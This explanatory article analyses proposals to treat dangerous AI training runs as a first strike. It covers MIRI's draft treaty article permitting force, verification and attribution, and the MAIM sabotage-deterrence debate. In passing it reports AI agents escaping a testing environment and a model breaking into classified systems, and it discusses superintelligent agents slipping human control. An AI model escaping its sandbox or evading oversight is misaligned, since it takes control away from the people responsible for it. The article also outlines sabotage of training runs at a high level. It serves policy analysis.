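# Verification and attribution under an AI treaty that treats a dangerous training run as a first strike

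## What it would mean to treat a training run as a first strike

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would treat training a sufficiently dangerous system as the start of an armed attack, so that states could respond with force. A treaty provision that does this for prohibited training runs is a first-strike clause, and no treaty in force contains one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has drafted a proposed treaty that would permit force against a prohibited run.

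### Training runs, compute and model weights

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces a prediction. Billions of adjustable numbers determine what it predicts. These numbers start out random. In training, computers run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the right one, and shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. A training run is this whole computation, including the later rounds in which developers adjust the model to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error.

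Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without repeating the training.

Compute is the computing power a training run uses, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of comparison, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so 20,000 of them would finish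 the run in about five weeks. Ten times as many chips could in principle finish it in three and a half days.

Lawmakers find the total number of operations in a training run convenient to regulate because a developer can calculate it before starting. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). This compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, since better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. This relates more closely to the danger but is much harder to measure.

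### First strike in nuclear strategy

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the opponent's ability to retaliate. It targets missile silos, bomber airfields, submarine ports and command posts. The term is narrower than "first use", which means firing any nuclear weapon before the enemy does, even a single one on a battlefield.

The usual protection against a first strike is a force that would survive one, such as submarines at sea. If both sides have such a force, neither gains by attacking first. The danger grows when a government doubts that its weapons would survive, because it then has a reason to fire them before it loses them. Its opponent can foresee this and so has a reason to attack even earlier. Pre-emption is the use of force against an attack that is about to happen. The law of self-defence is much less permissive of prevention, which is the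 use of force against a danger that may arise later.

### Why some people make the comparison

The comparison rests on a forecast about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. People who make the comparison give two reasons for alarm.

One is that such a system would be decisive. A state that had it might break into its rival's military networks, design new weapons, or find the forces on which retaliation depends. The rival would then be in the position of a country whose missiles are about to be destroyed, and if it waited for proof, it would act too late. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers a version of this in a report on superpowers and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human reasoning across the board). According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent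 development of AGI*, he wants Washington to prepare for the possibility that China gets there first, and discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack as the response less likely to bring large-scale retaliation. In the passage the article quotes, missiles and bombs are the option that would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", although the headline presents him as an advocate of bombing.

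Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related prediction in March 2025. As Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) summarises it, a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres.

The other reason is that nobody, including the developer, would control the system. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay in Persuasion, contrasts nuclear warheads, which are tools that people use, with superintelligent systems, which would be "agents able to pursue their own objectives with no human control over their actions" and strong enough to overpower national security institutions. As a sign of where things are heading, the essay cites General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that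 Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, broke into almost all of the classified systems in question within hours. Even taken at face value, this falls far short of disabling a submarine fleet, but it makes the first steps of the argument more plausible than they were a few years ago.

On both lines of reasoning, the danger arises in training, before any public release. Once the weights exist, their owner can copy and use them inside a closed building, and outsiders may see nothing. A system might also escape control before anyone has decided to deploy it. This worry is no longer confined to campaigners. In September 2026, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment.

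### Where the comparison strains

Unlike a missile strike, a training run does no damage by itself. It produces a file, and harm follows only if somebody runs the model, connects it to something that matters, and then either directs it at a victim or loses control of it. Any of these steps might not happen, and each gives other states another chance to intervene. Supporters of a first-strike clause can reply that a very capable system might pass through all of them within hours and unobserved, but that is a forecast about future systems, and the clause would have governments use force based on it.

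The outcome of a training run is also uncertain in a way that the outcome of a launch is not, because a developer knows in advance how much compute a run will use but discovers the model's abilities afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, list the difficulty of measuring AI's capabilities first among its differences from nuclear weapons. They also deny that AI is a race with a finish line. If they are right, a first-strike clause has a serious problem, because no single run is the attack when advantage builds up over dozens of runs, each a little larger or cleverer than the last.

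Intent also distinguishes a training run from a first strike. An incoming salvo of warheads can plausibly only be an attack, while a company that trains a large model may want to sell software. The argument from loss of control doesn't depend on intent, since a system that nobody controls is dangerous whatever its developers wanted. But most of the analogy is then lost, because nobody is attacking anyone and the developer's own population would be among the first victims. The situation looks more like a failing reactor near a border than a missile launch. A government that believed the argument would have its own reasons to stop the run, so a neighbour might do better to persuade it than to threaten it.

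An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is why nuclear planners worry so much about decisions made in minutes. A five-week training run gives other governments time to ask questions, visit the site and hold a meeting of heads of government. They have less time if the builders keep adding chips, and none if the first evidence arrives after the weights have been copied.

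Such a rule would also apply to the states that wrote it. Chinese laboratories are as intent on superintelligence as their American rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, and American laboratories have far more computing power. If training counts as an attack, China could invoke the clause against data centres in the United States at least as readily as the United States could invoke it against China. A raid on a rival's data centres during a crisis might also look like the start of a nuclear first strike.

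### The four questions

To invoke a first-strike clause, a government would have to answer four questions well enough to convince other governments.

The evidence needed to show that a run crossed the treaty's threshold depends on how that threshold is defined. If it is defined by compute, inspectors have to establish how many chips ran, for how long, and on what workload. If it is defined by capability, somebody has to test the model, and the finding depends on which tests they choose and how hard they try to draw out the capability. A state that suspects a run but has no access to it may be unable to do either.

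It can be hard to say which country is responsible for a training run, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a customer in a third. This arrangement is common enough that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A strike on the data centre would hit the host country, whose government might not have known what the company's customers were doing.

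Detection is timely if it comes early enough for a response to prevent the harm. After the first suspicion, analysts have to check the evidence, leaders have to decide what to do, and their decision has to be carried out. All of this has to happen before the run ends, or at the latest before copies of the weights leave the site.

States can respond to a suspected violation by asking for an explanation, demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions, sabotaging equipment or bombing a building, and the more severe responses require more certainty. Even accurate monitoring can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one large run in a thousand is prohibited, and that monitors catch 95 per cent of prohibited runs but wrongly flag 1 per cent of lawful ones. In a thousand runs, they would raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An alarm would then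 be good grounds for requesting a visit, but not for a missile attack unless further evidence separated the real case from the false ones.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are nowhere near an agreement of this sort. They held official talks on AI in 2024 and declared that year that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, but by mid-September, Hindustan Times reported, repeated delays had pushed the subject into a meeting about trade. China worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead, and American officials allege that China sends spies to the informal dialogues between academics and retired officials. Experts in both countries expected it to take longer to establish independent verification,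 which any binding agreement would need, than to begin exchanging information.

Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". The American name can mislead, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American work to China,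 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental war, and notes that they come with no verification or enforcement. The hotline set up in 1963 let Washington and Moscow talk during two Middle Eastern wars, and its successors gave President Barack Obama a way to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference in 2016. But states can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. In a dispute over a suspected training run, an incident channel would let one government question the other but would not establish whether the reply was true.

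The next occasion was the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On his return, he instead announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The understanding covers military use of AI but not training. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The joint declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads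 of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

Trump went somewhat further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone from a president who has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen meeting produced verification or a limit on training. The United States does try to hold back Chinese training through export controls, which make the H200 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under license, but these controls are unilateral and do not limit American developers.

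In early December the US and Chinese governments were trading accusations over new Chinese business regulations. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

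## The draft treaty that permits force against a prohibited training run

Article XII of a model agreement from MIRI's Technical Governance Team is the closest thing to a first-strike clause that anyone has written out in full. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the text with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restated it. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades, and they accept that no government is ready to sign.

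The idea of bombing data centres predates the draft. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He added that they should accept some risk of nuclear war, and many readers therefore thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He later said he had meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear-armed state that threatened to retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that join them and that an alliance striking an outsider would be extraordinary. But he thought governments should announce in advance what they would fight over, and blamed both world wars on a failure to do so. MIRI's draft likewise covers states that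 have not joined and gives advance warning.

### The limits and who would run them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, and below 10²² anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Many of these models are openly available, so the draft limits how much people can improve them but doesn't try to stop people from using them.

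These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They would have preferred a capability threshold but used compute as the available proxy. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

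An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, so either government could block a decision. An inspectorate under the council, called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would keep the registers of chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the thresholds. The CTB's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

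A developer who wants to train in the monitored band has to give the CTB its code, an estimate of the compute, and supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, then have to approve the run in writing. The CTB can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees something worrying. A Chinese official in California could therefore hold up a run only slightly larger than what sixteen H100s can finish in a week. Neither country seems likely to accept this today.

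### How inspectors would find and watch the chips

Outsiders cannot see how many operations a training run uses, so the draft controls training mainly by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each party has to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Each party also gives the CTB a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. Broken chips count as working until the CTB certifies their destruction, so a government cannot write off working chips and keep them.

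Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that they can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave while the draft was in progress, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the processor dies in these chips. Once the chips were in a declared facility, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was using them for prohibited training, and the facility would have to shut down if they couldn't.

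The figure of 16 H100s comes from the training limits. The authors calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone planning a prohibited run would in practice have to hide a larger cluster. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. In his talk, Scher worried that the United States and China might both "siphon a bit off to the side" before the count and set up secret projects with some of their best scientists.

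To detect violations, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies, on whistleblowers, whom the parties promise asylum, and on challenge inspections. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles that leave. Those searches would catch a lorry full of chips but perhaps not a copy of the model's weights, which can also be sent over a network.

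A challenge inspection requires approval by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for the state under suspicion. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory, for example in Texas or Inner Mongolia. They are the two governments most capable of a dangerous run, and the only ones that can refuse a challenge inspection. If one refused, the other would have to rely on its own spies and on the inspectors already stationed in the refusing state's declared facilities.

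### The Protective Actions article

Article XII permits what it calls Protective Actions. It begins with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft treaty states that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and that because of its scale and speed, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". It does not call a training run an armed attack, and it is doubtful that a treaty can extend the right of self-defence so far. Although the draft uses the word "pre-emptive", much of what it permits is prevention, since a party may act against someone who is only about to begin work aimed at superintelligence. The work has to be imminent, but the catastrophe it might lead to could be years away.

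A party may use force when it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of any of six articles. These cover the general ban, the training limits, undeclared chips, chip production, the monitoring of chip use and restricted research. The draft doesn't define credible evidence. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection, so on the wording alone a government needs hardly more evidence to attack a site than to request an inspection of it. Using force also takes less agreement, because any party may do so on its own judgement, while an inspection requires the consent of both council members.

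Under a clause in the draft's definitions, the parties are to assume that development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits and lacks the CTB's authorisation. This makes the evidence easier to supply, because an accuser has to show that a run was too large but not that the model was dangerous or that anyone meant it to be. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and none of the 50 to 100 models already over the training limits in 2025 came close to that. The presumption doesn't cover hidden chips or forbidden research, so an accuser would still have to show what those were for.

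The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military action to destroy hardware or disable a facility. They are a last resort, to be used after trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that wanted to skip the earlier steps could nearly always invoke this exception, because sanctions take months or years to work and a training run may take five weeks.

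Some of the limits are firmer. A party may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory or resources, and it has to stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over. It also has to limit harm to civilians, but only where practical and "subject to mission requirements". At the start, or as soon as security allows, it publishes a statement, which doesn't have to include evidence. The statement explains the action's purpose, names the activities and assets it targets, and promises to stop once the conditions it sets out are met.

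The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order extra monitoring of the party responsible, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. But the council decides by consensus, so penalizing the United States or China for an action it carried out would require that country's own consent.

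### The version on the book's website

A second version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits and 16-chip threshold but very different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency replaces the CTB and answers to a conference of all parties. This version is probably the earlier design, since Scher's August 2025 talk also described an international agency.

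| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China, by consensus | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, by majority |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may start when | American and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing | the agency approves, or 30 days pass without a reply or an extension |
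| A challenge inspection needs | both council members | a majority of the council |
| Details of declared runs go to | the United States and China | all parties, but only if the agency finds a violation |
| A Protective Action needs | one party's decision | one party's decision |
| Review afterwards | by the council | by the council, which reports to the conference of all parties |

The paper's article matches Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* almost word for word, but it drops the report to all parties and replaces "shall" with the present tense, so that "Parties shall minimize collateral harm" becomes "Parties minimize collateral harm". Lawyers usually read "shall" as the sign of a binding duty, though the change may only be meant to make the language plainer.

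The institutions matter more than the wording. Under the website's rules, a majority of fifteen states could condemn an American or Chinese strike, and neither country alone could stop an inspection of its own sites. The paper drops both provisions to create a structure that the United States and China might conceivably join. It states openly that decision-making power in the agreement should reflect who holds power in AI.

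### A suspected run in a country outside the agreement

Suppose a country outside the treaty has acquired 20,000 H100s and put them in a building near its capital. Satellite images show new cooling equipment, and the electricity use fits a cluster of that size. An informant tells a neighbouring state that has joined the treaty that a five-week training run began yesterday.

The neighbour can pass this to the CTB, which gives everything it receives to the United States and China. The council can then ask the host for information or propose a challenge inspection. The host hasn't joined the agreement, so it isn't bound by the deadlines for members, which are 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, five days to clarify and, after a vote for an inspection, 24 hours to open the building. It can refuse, and the draft leaves open whether a refusal counts as evidence.

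The neighbour can decide alone to attack, without a finding by the CTB or a vote of the council, and neither the United States nor China can veto its decision. If the two countries disagree about the evidence, the council can neither recommend nor forbid a strike.

The satellite images and electricity data suggest that the chips exist but don't show what they are computing. Running an existing model for paying customers would also use plenty of power without any training, so the case for a prohibited run depends on the informant. If the informant is right, then at a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, the cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 35 hours, and the presumption about superintelligence applies. The host, which never accepted the treaty's limits, may protest that it is training a weather model. The draft lets a party ask the CTB to exempt activities that the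 director-general considers safe, but it has no procedure for a non-party to apply and no rule for rebutting the presumption, so the host has no official way to show that the run is harmless.

How quickly the neighbour has to act is also debatable. The draft treaty sets short deadlines for disputes to encourage parties to wait for a ruling before using force. Even for a member, the steps could take six days plus the council's deliberations. In six days, this cluster would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models have used more than that, so a week's delay would probably be safe with today's algorithms. A cluster with a million chips would do 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same six days, and the case for waiting would be weaker.

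Suppose the neighbour bombs the building, kills some of the night shift, and learns that the informant was wrong. The council may find that the strike was unnecessary, but the draft doesn't settle whether to judge it by the evidence the neighbour had or by what turned out to be true. On the first test, an honest mistake based on a credible source might pass. The draft doesn't provide for compensation. Any party can complain about the misuse of Protective Actions, but the host isn't a party, so a friendly member would have to complain for it. The ban on reprisals doesn't bind the host either, so it would be free to retaliate. If it had nuclear weapons, it might use them, a risk Yudkowsky thought governments should be willing to run.

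If the United States had carried out the strike and China thought it unjustified, the agreement would offer even less. The ban on reprisals protects only actions that meet the article's requirements. The two governments would disagree about whether the strike met them, and the council would need both governments to settle the matter. The agreement therefore has no means of resolving a dispute over the use of force between the two governments whose cooperation it depends on.

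### Why the authors included force, and what they count as costs

Arms-control agreements usually don't mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues state it openly because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. Deterrence has to work on leaders who believe, wrongly in the authors' view, that a hastily built superintelligence would serve them. Writing the rule down also lets the authors attach conditions to it. MIRI adds that states that understand the danger may attack one another's projects with or without an agreement, and that the draft is meant to give them alternatives.

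This last argument has some merit, since a government that expected its whole population to die would hardly wait for a treaty's permission. But the conditions are weakest before the first strike, when they matter most, because the attacker needs nobody's agreement and doesn't have to show anyone its evidence. The promise not to retaliate may even make a strike more tempting, because the attacker would have less to fear.

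The draft cites as precedents the Security Council's power to authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that states agree beforehand that any one of them may do so. Chapter VII comes closest, but it requires a Security Council vote, whereas Article XII makes an appeal to the Council only one of the steps to try before using force. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition of the kind that former enemies form against a common threat. That description fits Article XII better than the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation on which much of the rest of the draft is based.

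A state that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. MIRI has argued that the agreement could work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. If so, a non-member would rarely obtain 20,000 chips, and cases like the hypothetical one would be uncommon.

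The authors list the costs frankly. The world would go without useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Some of the powers involved could help authoritarian governments, although the authors think the present course carries a greater risk of that. They don't list war, although they acknowledge in Article XII that Protective Actions are harmful and escalatory. They also don't estimate how often parties might use Protective Actions or how often those uses would be mistaken.

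The authors also considered the objection that their draft is too permissive. It lets existing chips keep running, so a country that broke out of the agreement could begin a large run quickly, and a government that discovered the violation might have only days or weeks to decide whether to use force. If the chips were destroyed and the supply chain dismantled, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors kept the chips partly for political reasons and partly so that people could go on using current AI.

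## The proposal to deter training runs by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published eight months before the MIRI team's draft, argued that governments would attack a dangerous AI project whether or not a treaty allowed it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in reply. Under MAIM, a state holds back from trying to build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

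### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the two fears behind the first-strike comparison. A rival might lose control of a superintelligence, or might keep control and use it to neutralize everyone else's nuclear weapons. A government that saw a rival getting close to building a superintelligence would feel threatened either way.

The step they fear most is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A country that began with a lead of a few months could finish far ahead, so they treat a recursion as a bid for dominance. They also think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control.

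Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. Large data centres stand above ground, where nothing can currently stop a hypersonic missile, and building them underground would take three to five times as long. An intelligence agency would need only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default and that governments only have to recognise this. This is both a prediction and a recommendation, and critics have complained that the two are hard to separate.

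### From espionage to missiles

The possible responses form a ladder, which is meant to let each side see what would come next and back down. At the bottom is espionage against a developer's offices, phones and internal messages. Next is covert sabotage, which includes stealing the model weights, spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often than they should. In overt sabotage, attackers delete code or use cyberattacks to visibly disrupt a data centre or its power plant. Above this are physical attacks on the same buildings, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. At the top are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

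Under the proposal, covert sabotage is attractive partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, in which case the attacker avoids a diplomatic crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several further measures to keep the standoff stable, though they do not mean it to last for decades. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They would put data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not hit a city. They would keep large stocks of chips away from rogue states and terrorists, whom threats might not deter. They would also use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, so that nobody destroys a data centre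 that only runs a chatbot. Eventually AI systems might carry out these inspections, reading a developer's code on site and reporting only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model.

### No agreed threshold and no inspector

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself which projects are destabilising, gathers its own evidence and acts when it is alarmed enough. It doesn't have to show the evidence to anyone or admit to the attack. MIRI's Protective Actions article also leaves the decision to one state, but only after the parties have agreed on a compute threshold and set up an inspectorate, and it requires the attacker to publish a statement. The simplest form of MAIM has none of these. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement, but a state can start making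 threats without them.

The reply also comes close to making the legal claim behind a first-strike clause. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the pursuit of superintelligent dominance is itself coercive and "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But if the act of war is a bid for dominance, an accuser has to show that the other government intends to dominate, and measuring a training run cannot establish that intent.

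### Progress is hard to observe

Jason Ross Arnold expects governments to both overestimate and underestimate their rivals' AI progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that put China ahead.

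Agencies can watch chips and data centres, but these are incomplete signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. A breakthrough could also come too fast for analysts to interpret, and at least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, some at several sites. Watching them more closely is also risky, because spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods. Mutual suspicion could then create the same pressure to strike first as in a nuclear crisis.

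Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for transparency and an escalation ladder that starts low. This defends the transparency measures well but the threat less well, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has promised nothing.

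### Red lines are unclear

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It gives the personal views of Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty. Three of the conditions concern the red line. A state must be able to communicate it and monitor it, and a rival must not be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing it.

He argues that an intelligence recursion makes a poor red line because it is the last possible moment to react and might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Laboratories are also automating their research little by little, which strategists call salami slicing, so there may never be one step that justifies an attack. An earlier line, based on what a model can do, is hard to apply because a model's abilities are difficult to predict and developers can improve them considerably after the main training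 run.

Abecassis also finds the plan for obtaining inspections circular. Under the plan, a state demands access by threatening to attack if its rival crosses the line, but without access it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. If it proves shorter, transparency could support earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify a vague line over time through talks, and if talks failed, a rival would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

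The power grid is only a partial parallel. Everyone can see a blackout, so the unclear part is how much damage is too much. Two governments could disagree about whether a recursion had begun at all. Sabotage also works as a warning only if the victim recognises it, but the covert methods on the ladder are attractive because the victim may not notice the sabotage.

### Sabotage may fail or only delay

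Nuclear deterrence works because a missile launch is unmistakable, the target knows who fired, and enough weapons would survive to make retaliation devastating. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each of these features. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. The attacker also runs a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if American leaders believed this, a Chinese threat of sabotage would not deter them.

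Abecassis adds that engineers monitor training closely and can restart from the last good copy of a model, so a corrupted run only delays the project. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down but didn't stop either.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with MAD is misleading. MAIM means disabling a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or knowing who carried one out. They also say that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it carried on anyway, other states would learn how dangerous its intentions were.

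These benefits are real, but the aim is now to slow superintelligence and learn about the people who want it, rather than to prevent it. Whether a delay is worth the risk of war depends on how governments use the extra months. If the attacker spends them catching up, the race will be closer and no safer.

Mazarr, a critic of the proposal at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also stop the attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which a rival would have to strike or submit. He proposes that the two countries promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that they harden, conceal and disperse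 their data centres. MAIM, by contrast, requires data centres to stay exposed so that each side can threaten the other's.

### Whether the premises hold

MAIM also rests on assumptions about what governments believe and how much they would risk. In their April article, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would bring world domination, because China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American model weights, and might be able to keep its nuclear forces usable. They also doubted that governments would be confident enough of the danger to act. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one and that intelligence agencies are already paying attention. They added that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

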